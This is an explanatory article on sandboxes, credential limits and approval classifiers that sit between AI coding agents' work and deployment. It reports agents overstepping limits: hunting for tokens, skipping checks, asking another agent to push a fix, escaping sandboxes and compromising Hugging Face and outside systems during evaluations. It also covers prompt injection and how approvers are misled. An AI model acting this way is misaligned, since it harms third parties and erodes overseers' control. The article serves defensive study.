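# Authorization gates between an AI coding agent's output and deployment

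## The path from an agent's edit to a deployed product

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out many engineering steps, such as editing files and running commands, without a person doing each one. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Agents now do more than write source code. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) also lists building firmware (the software stored in a device to run its hardware), drafting circuit schematics and preparing files for manufacture.

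An artifact is anything this work produces that an organization could release, such as a commit, a program build, a firmware image, or a set of board fabrication files. An effect is an action with consequences outside the agent's workspace, such as deploying a program, flashing a device, or ordering a part. Gates are points between artifacts and effects where work stops unless it meets stated conditions, which can require a passing test, a named person's signature, or both. The placement of gates matters a good deal because a faulty artifact does no harm until someone runs or builds it.

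### One change, from prompt to production

In a hypothetical example from Koch, a company wants to add a temperature sensor to a device it already sells and let customers fetch the readings through an API, an interface that other programs use to request data. The job involves a web service, the device's firmware and its circuit board. The web service is the simplest place to start.

An engineer types a prompt describing the change they want. The agent reads the project, edits source files in a working copy, and makes a commit, a saved snapshot of the edits in the project's version history. The commit sits on a branch, a parallel line of that history, so the shared version does not change. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the shared version, with a page where reviewers can read the changes and comment. The pull request triggers continuous integration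 (CI), in which servers automatically build the program from source and run its tests. If the tests pass and the reviewers agree, a person or an automated rule merges the branch into the shared version. A release designates one built version for users, and deployment installs it on the machines that serve them, called production.

Real pipelines are less orderly than this. On Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, a single commit can produce a preview, a temporary copy of the whole application at its own address, before anyone merges the change. Teams can also deploy code with a new feature switched off and turn it on later, so the release comes after the deployment. *The Rollback Is the Product*, a blog post by the developer paddo (2026), quotes Vercel as saying that deploying and releasing then "become two separate decisions".

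The path continues after deployment. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes what happens when an alert fires in production at the company. An agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes up the incident and sometimes writes a fix, which is a new edit and has to go through the whole path again.

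### Where the path forks

For the device itself, the build produces a firmware image, a file containing the device's program. The company signs the image cryptographically so that devices can reject images from anyone else. It then flashes the device, which means writing the image into its memory, over a cable or, for devices that customers already own, over the air.

The circuit board takes another route. Here the agent edits a schematic, which records what connects to what, and a layout, which fixes where the parts and the copper go. Design software exports these as a manufacturing package: Gerber files for the layers, drill files for the holes, a list of components. The effect comes when somebody sends the package to a factory with an order. Koch's profiles of the three kinds of work give roughly this picture:

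| Kind of work | Artifacts | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Commit, program build, container image | Merge, package publication, deployment, database migration |
| Firmware | Linked binary, signed image | Signing, release, flashing, over-the-air update |
| Circuit board | Board revision, component set, manufacturing package | Design release, purchase, fabrication, assembly |

The branches still depend on one another after they split. Suppose a new board revision moves the sensor's interrupt line, the wire on which it signals the processor, to a different pin. The old firmware still compiles and its test results still exist, but the results from the pin-assignment tests and the tests on real hardware no longer apply to the product. The web API may need no new work. Koch therefore has separate decisions for fabrication, firmware release and software deployment, and permission for one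 never carries over to another.

### Reach, action and effect

People who ask whether an agent is "safe to run" are often asking several things at once. It helps to pull them apart:

- **What can the agent reach?** This concerns the files, network addresses and credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) available to it. A sandbox, an environment that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces, sets these limits before the agent does anything.
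- **Which actions may it take?** This concerns single commands within that reach, such as deleting a branch or installing a package. A person may answer a permission prompt, or a second model may decide.
- **May its finished output take effect?** This concerns the artifact, whoever or whatever made it.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. An agent in a tight sandbox, making only edits that everyone would allow, can still write a sensor driver for the wrong pin, which becomes a problem when someone flashes it to the device. Conversely, a reviewer who reads every line of a finished patch may have no way of knowing that the agent uploaded a credential while working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster.

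Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, the agent, on its own initiative, messaged another Claude instance over Slack and asked that instance, which could write code, to push the fix. Posting the message was permitted, but it gave the agent an indirect route to deployment, which its designers had missed because they had not considered what it could do through other agents. A human review gate later in the process caught the change. Clinton concludes that the boundary belongs around access and actions, and that neither a model's instructions nor beliefs about what it can do will serve as one. This is one anecdote, from a company whose review happened to catch the change, but it is hard to see how instructions alone would have closed that route.

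### Approval and authorization

Approval and authorization mean different things here, though they are near synonyms in ordinary speech. An approval is a decision, by a person or a model, that an action or artifact may proceed. Authorization is the system's permission for one named effect on one exact artifact. The system grants it only after checking the approvals and the evidence.

A reviewer may approve a pull request in the morning, and the agent may add another commit in the afternoon. The approval is genuine, but it applies to an earlier version of the code than the one the team is about to merge. Koch proposes checking again, immediately before the action takes effect, that the artifact's digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) and the policy have not changed, and that the approver still has authority.

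Approvals can also be applied to actions they don't cover. Anthropic studied dangerous actions that its automated approver had let through. In most of the cases it examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, it took a request to clean up a pull request as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server. In other cases, the user had approved only a similar action earlier in the session.

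Even a sound authorization does not establish that the permitted effect occurred or turned out well. A deployment command can time out and leave the operator unsure whether the new version is running. Koch treats eligibility, execution, the observed outcome and its acceptability as four separate facts. Koch's scheme is a design with reference code and tests, and no field trial has yet shown that it lowers defect rates. The distinction between approval and authorization is valid even without the scheme, since people sometimes merge the wrong commit.

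### Effects with no undo

How strict a gate needs to be depends heavily on whether the action it controls is reversible. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves actions in place of a human, lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check, because version control keeps the older text and lets people review the edits. Auto mode has default rules against force-pushing over history, mass-deleting cloud storage and sending internal data outside the company.

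Production has its own irreversible effects. Paddo's list includes sent email, transferred money and mobile app releases. Database migrations, which change how a database organizes its data, are a less obvious case. A team may expect to undo a bad feature by switching it off, but if the migration deleted a column that the old code reads, the old code fails too. Engineers can avoid this by adding the new structure first and keeping both versions working for a while before removing the old one. Reversibility therefore depends partly on how engineers prepare a change, not just on the type of command. Circuit boards leave less room for such preparation, because once the factory has etched the copper, a correction requires rework by hand or a second order.

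Reversibility is also separate from blast radius, the amount of damage an action can do if it goes wrong. At a 2026 conference that Vercel (2026) summarizes, André Balleyguier of Anthropic advised judging each agent action on both. For example, an engineer who flashes a bad firmware image onto a single prototype at their desk can reflash it over a cable in a few minutes. If the same image goes over the air to every device sold and stops them from starting, those devices may be unable to receive the repair.

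### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's threat model for auto mode gives four causes.

The first is overeagerness, in which the agent works on what the user asked for but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check. Such behavior is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving, and it is until the agent exceeds what the user would approve.

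An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may assume that a shared resource exists only for tests, or that someone else's branch is its own. In a similar logged case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to a colleague.

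In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output that an agent will read. The agent's language model receives both these and its user's instructions as text, and it has no fully dependable way to tell them apart. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can therefore try to steer it. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to post `.env` to a certain web address "for validation". A `.env` file usually holds a project's passwords and keys, so an agent that complies gives them to the attacker. Attackers can also use third-party packages, and Clinton counts poisoned dependencies among the main threats that Anthropic's controls address.

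The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it checks for misalignment in every model it releases.

Blocking the action works in all four cases, and nobody has to determine the cause first. The list leaves out ordinary bugs. An agent can stay inside its sandbox, run only harmless commands, follow its instructions faithfully and still produce code with a security hole. Clinton includes this among the threats, as familiar kinds of vulnerability now arriving in greater volume. Limits on what the agent can reach and checks on its commands will not find the hole, so a person or a tool has to examine the code itself.

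### How much work now takes this path

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the attribution has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (27 October 2026), a French article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, put the share at 90%. The share may not have risen ten points since May, because Anthropic's leaders had already given estimates of 90% or more using a wider count that includes scripts and experimental code.

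Anthropic makes the agent in question, so it is not a typical software company. Vercel's customers are a broader group. In June 2026 Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from fewer than 3% six months earlier. The total was around six million deployments a day. As paddo points out, these figures include previews, and agents generate a lot of them. The share is therefore better read as a measure of who starts a change than of how much agent-written code real users were running. Vercel later reported a 28-fold increase in agent-triggered deployments over twelve months, but this is a raw count, and the number of developers on the platform tripled over the same period.

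GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic, though that count does not separate agents from people. Inside Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

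## Confining the agent: file, network and credential limits

Nobody can watch every command an agent runs at these volumes, so the sandbox, which sets the first limits on the agent, has to enforce them without human supervision.

### From a command to the kernel

A program writes to a disk or opens a network connection through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks each request before carrying it out. Normally the kernel checks whether the user who started the program has permission. That does little to restrain an agent, because the agent runs under the engineer's account and can do whatever the engineer can, such as overwriting a shell startup file or reading a private key. A sandbox adds narrower rules that apply to a process (a running program) regardless of its user's permissions.

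Suppose the agent working on the temperature sensor installs a package whose install script tries to add a line to the engineer's shell startup file, which is outside the project.

1. The coding tool starts the install command inside the sandbox, so the rules are in place before the command does anything.
2. The package manager starts the install script as a child process, and the kernel gives the child its parent's restrictions.
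3. The script asks the kernel to open the startup file for writing.
4. The kernel finds that this process may not write there and returns an error. The file stays as it was.
5. The agent reads the error. It can do without the package, or it can make an escalation request, which goes to a person or a second model.

Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Seatbelt checks requests against a written profile. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, where directories outside the project can be read-only or missing. It can also give the process a network with no route to the outside. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, the Linux version of Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel filter that blocks chosen kinds of request.

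Blocking all network access is simple, but an agent often needs to download something. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code's sandbox allows network access only through a proxy server, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy checks each domain against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and prompts the user about any new one.

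Inheritance matters because an agent does much of its work through other programs, such as `git`, package managers and test runners, and those start further programs. If the limits covered only the agent's own file-editing tool, any script could get around them. A child process can add restrictions but cannot remove the ones it inherited. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which an agent launched a second copy of Codex with the flag that turns off the sandbox and approvals, although the job did not need it. If the first copy's sandbox encloses the second, the outer limits still apply, and the flag only stops the second copy from adding its own.

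Anthropic argues that file and network limits must be used together. An agent with open network access can send out any key it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere can alter the files that set its limits. The defaults in both products mainly restrict writing outside the project. On an ordinary laptop, an agent may therefore be able to read a private key, and then only the network limit stops it from sending the key out.

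### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt confine individual commands on a machine the engineer also uses. A container packages a program with its own file system and network settings but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware that another program simulates.

| Boundary | Strength | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
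|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | Depends on the shared kernel and on precise rules | Very low; commands start almost at once and use the tools already installed | Often, every file the engineer can read |
| Container | Depends on the shared kernel, but starts with few files | Someone has to build and maintain the image | Everything placed inside, including credentials |
| Virtual machine | Strongest of these, since an attacker must also get past the simulated hardware | More memory, slower starts, often a bill for remote servers | Everything placed inside, and any service it can reach |

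Much of the benefit of a fresh container or virtual machine is that it lacks the browser sessions, old tokens and other projects that accumulate on a laptop. Anthropic has moved its engineers' coding to remote virtual machines with an allowlist for outbound traffic. Clinton notes that companies used to adopt remote coding mainly to protect their intellectual property, and that the more mature teams now use it to contain agents.

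One layer of confinement can also stop another from working. Codex can run its Linux sandbox inside a container, but container software such as Docker may block the kernel features that the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container the boundary and running Codex inside it with full access. It warns that a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

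Codex also depends on bubblewrap on Linux and shows a warning at startup if it is missing. Teams can test the limits directly with a Codex command that runs any program in its sandbox. Trying to write outside the project or reach a forbidden address takes a minute and is better evidence that the limits work than a line in a configuration file.

### Codex: three modes and a separate network switch

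OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for local work:

- **`read-only`**: Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- **`workspace-write`**: Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the project directory, and it can also write to temporary directories. Network access is off by default.
- **`danger-full-access`**: Codex runs with no file or network restrictions.

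Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control, where an engineer can recover the old text, and `read-only` for other folders. Even in `workspace-write`, some paths inside the project stay read-only. One is `.git`, which holds the project's history and its hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. An agent that could write a hook could leave code that later runs outside the sandbox when the engineer uses Git. Codex also protects `.codex`, its settings directory.

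The network settings are easy to get wrong. `network_access` lets commands in `workspace-write` reach the network. A separate feature, `network_proxy`, restricts that traffic to permitted domains, but it is off by default and doesn't open the network by itself. An engineer who turns on `network_access` but forgets `network_proxy` gives every command unrestricted outbound access.

With the proxy on, outside destinations are unreachable until someone adds a rule allowing them, and deny rules always override allow rules. Codex also blocks private network addresses by default, even when an allowed domain resolves to one. An attacker who controls a domain may still get around this block through DNS rebinding, which means giving a harmless address when Codex checks the name and a private one when the command connects. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk without removing it, and advises organizations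 that expect such attacks to also filter outbound traffic at a lower level.

By default, Codex's web search uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes the agent less likely to encounter planted instructions, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

OpenAI sets requirements for Codex that its own engineers cannot override. The sample configuration in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) permits only the first two modes, which rules out full access. Its network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login service. It blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex can log each connection that the proxy allows or denies, and the security team uses these logs to investigate alerts.

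The same configuration lets some read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing a pull request or reading logs from a server cluster. These commands run with whatever access the engineer's tools have, and the agent receives the output. Each such rule expands what the agent can read, so it deserves as much scrutiny as a new domain on the allowlist.

### Claude Code: a sandbox beside the permission mode

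Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start. By default, commands can read and write in the working directory but cannot modify files outside it, and all internet traffic goes through a proxy. Users can change the permitted paths and domains. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, users turned it on with `/sandbox`.

The sandbox is separate from the permission mode, which determines whether Claude asks before it acts. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode unless someone has set another mode. A user can combine auto mode with the sandbox, but a session in auto mode may have a model reviewing its commands and no sandbox around them. If the model wrongly allows a command in such a session, only the permissions of the engineer's account limit the damage.

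Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure attacks stopped or harm prevented. Fewer prompts can still improve safety indirectly, because people who have to approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

The launch post overstates the protection when it describes even a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated". An allowlist restricts destinations, and many useful destinations accept data from anyone. A team that permits github.com so that its agent can fetch libraries also opens a path to an attacker's repository on the same site, and an injected instruction could supply the credential needed to write there. Teams can reduce this risk by writing further rules for Claude Code's proxy to apply to outgoing traffic. Clinton makes a more modest and defensible claim about the remote machines at Anthropic, which is that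 the allowlist reduces the ways out to a small set of monitored services.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent cannot leak a key that is not in its sandbox. The cloud version of Codex therefore splits each job into two phases. During setup, scripts can use the network and the project's secrets to install what the job needs. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

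That arrangement fails when the agent needs a credential during its work, for example to push a branch to GitHub. Claude Code on the web handles this with a second proxy. Inside the sandbox, Git has a credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the push goes to the permitted branch. If both pass, it attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the sandbox gets the limited credential but not the token.

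When a service has no proxy to keep its credential outside the sandbox, a real credential has to go inside. It should expire soon and grant little access. A token that can read one repository for fifteen minutes is much less useful to a thief than an engineer's personal token, which may work for months on every project the engineer can see.

Clinton's rule is to give each agent its own single-purpose identity with the minimum permissions for its job. An agent that uses an engineer's account gets all of the engineer's access, and the logs may not show which of them did what. A separate identity also lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. Anthropic records every tool call, automated approval and message between agents in its central security log, and Clinton's team treats agents as a new type of insider threat.

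### Access to other agents

Anthropic's incident-response agent had a narrow identity of this kind, but it still got its fix to human review by asking another agent to push it. Anyone who sets an agent's permissions therefore has to account for what other agents would do at its request. They also have to account for shared places where one agent can write and another can read, such as a ticket queue or a package store, even if nobody intended agents to communicate there.

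Anthropic continued to allow the contact, and its agents now routinely message one another on Slack. Clinton advises companies that let agents coordinate to keep them on the channels people use. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model that reviews commands also reviews each message sent through the agent-messaging tool before the other agent receives it.

### Harm inside the limits

A sandbox does not check whether code is correct, and it does not stop destructive commands that stay within the agent's permissions. In OpenAI's tests of its long-running model, the agent's shell commands kept hanging, and it ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine. The command timed out before it took effect. On a laptop, an agent with permission to edit a project can delete a day's uncommitted work without exceeding its permissions. OpenAI advises users to commit often so they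 can undo changes in small steps. Tighter permissions would prevent more of this harm, but the agent needs to be able to change the project to do its job.

### Agents that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had acted on real outside systems during tests. Most of the cases occurred in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have, to measure what the models could do without them.

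In a case closer to everyday engineering, an internal OpenAI model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its user told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and opened the pull request. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed past situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

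The most serious case also came from OpenAI, whose models broke out of their isolation during internal evaluations in July and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the escape to previously unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software packages. The sandboxes had no internet access, but they were allowed to connect to this service, which could reach the internet. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also used the service to work together by leaving messages for one another.

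In late May, an OpenAI team noticed unintended internet access and messages between agents, but the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not know how extensive this activity was. The company already monitored most of its internal coding-agent use, but not these evaluations. In hindsight, it estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

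The company has since begun moving workloads that run model-written code into more isolated sandboxes. It also built network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service no longer opens a path to the internet, and it is investing in continuous tests of these boundaries. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

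OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. The prompt had told them they had no internet access, and they initially took the real systems for part of the exercise. One model recognized that its target was real and continued, while another stopped.

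Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Irregular also notified OpenAI of a similar incident, in which an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target.

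The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes two of the 19 events AISI identified to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and states that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet. AISI no longer enables internet access by default for these tests. OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing, including isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run.

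This evidence doesn't show how often ordinary coding agents fail, because cybersecurity tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles and testers run them thousands of times. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in such a test. It found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Companies that rely on a sandbox should still take the open connection at Irregular seriously, because it resulted from a setting that nobody had checked and required no exceptional ability from the model.

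Anthropic at first judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. It acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

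Outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a list of practices. They should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and keep the keys for the model's API outside it. They should also have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. In their prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that it has no access, since that may be false.

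In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude had worked around access restrictions or the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic called the effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than the earlier incidents. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Software teams cannot always do the same, because their agents may need current packages and documentation, so agents will still sometimes request access across the boundary.

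## Approving the agent's actions: people, classifiers and observed effects

Those requests need a decision, and so do risky commands in sessions without a sandbox. The simplest method is the permission prompt, which shows the engineer a command and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code and Codex can instead pass the decision to a classifier, a second model that reads the proposed action and part of the conversation, then allows or blocks the action. Caper, an experimental system, first runs the command in a workspace it can restore, then decides based on what the command did.

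All of these approvers can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that an approver lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an approver that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero.

### People at the prompt

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study and had them work in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

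The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

One might hope to do better by using both. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

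| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six (5%) of those it let through. Six commands are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that a person answering routine prompts is good at catching what a classifier misses.

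The exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and being paid to complete a session gave them a reason to hurry. An engineer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, published the study to justify turning auto mode on by default. A more serious problem is that the announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the experiment, so the two can't be compared on how well they let safe work through, which is half of an approver's job.

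Still, Anthropic's usage data point the same way. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work. Part of that gap is to be expected, because most commands are harmless and a rejected plan often just means that the user wants the job done differently. But plans are probably also easier to judge, because users see them once, before the work starts, and in terms they have opinions about, while a permission prompt interrupts them with a line of shell syntax.

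Many people also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules cover every Python or Node.js command, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### What developers say about their own approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers led from North Carolina State University, found little sign that developers who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. Respondents reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among developers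 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Of the respondents who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, against 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear about more incidents and to approve more actions. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the rest for six of the seven action types.

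These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible. More encouragingly, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line listings of code changes) were less likely to approve four of the action types without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

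Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. One interviewee said the prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents said they check more carefully when a request involves writes, deletions or higher privileges (76.6%) or is unexpected (63.6%). Over 60% would never let an agent read sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

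An experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, suggests that having people write down such firm limits in advance may work less well than asking them each time. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies they wrote themselves stopped less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review, and participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up.

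### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed order of checks, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one covering all Python commands, because they would let almost any action skip the classifier.
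2. It lets through read-only actions and edits inside the project, apart from a list of protected paths. The first time the agent reads a file outside the project, it asks the user.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job.

When Anthropic described the design in March 2026, the classifier worked in two stages. The model first produced a one-word answer, under instructions to err toward blocking. If it flagged the action, it processed the same material again and reasoned before deciding. Most actions passed the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely ran. The second stage cut the false-block rate on employees' real work from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also reversed some correct blocks, which raised the miss rate on a set of real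 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot argue for a bad command. It also withholds the contents of files, web pages and other tool outputs. If an attacker plants a note asking for the `.env` file, the classifier never receives the note, but it can detect that the agent is about to send the file somewhere the user never mentioned.

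The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or tool outputs. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never named a job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up. When Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read and carried the agent's framing. When it saw only the proposed actions, without user messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

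Anthropic has since added back to the classifier's input a few facts that the agent cannot easily distort. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks the project's version-control status itself and passes the result to the classifier. It also looks up whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. A separate detector scans incoming tool outputs for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

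When a main agent hands work to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's session, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, each action along the way, and the work before the main agent receives it.

Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier returns no verdict. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Unattended runs have no user to ask, and in March they ended when they reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This is more convenient, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

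### How Codex auto-review decides

Codex reviews far fewer actions, because anything its sandbox permits runs without review. When the agent asks permission to go beyond the sandbox, a separate Codex agent decides in place of the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer does not change the sandbox's limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for the use of auto-review inside OpenAI in April. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

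Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer receives tool outputs as well as the conversation, and it can run read-only checks. This gives it more context but also exposes it to any text planted in those outputs. Neither design shows the approver the agent's hidden reasoning.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, and the retry still goes through the reviewer.

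OpenAI's testers could, in some cases, mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. They add that it would not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox, where nothing goes to review.

### How often the classifiers miss

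The companies' published miss rates cover quite different test sets:

| Published | Approver | Test set | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Auto mode | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| March 2026 | Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
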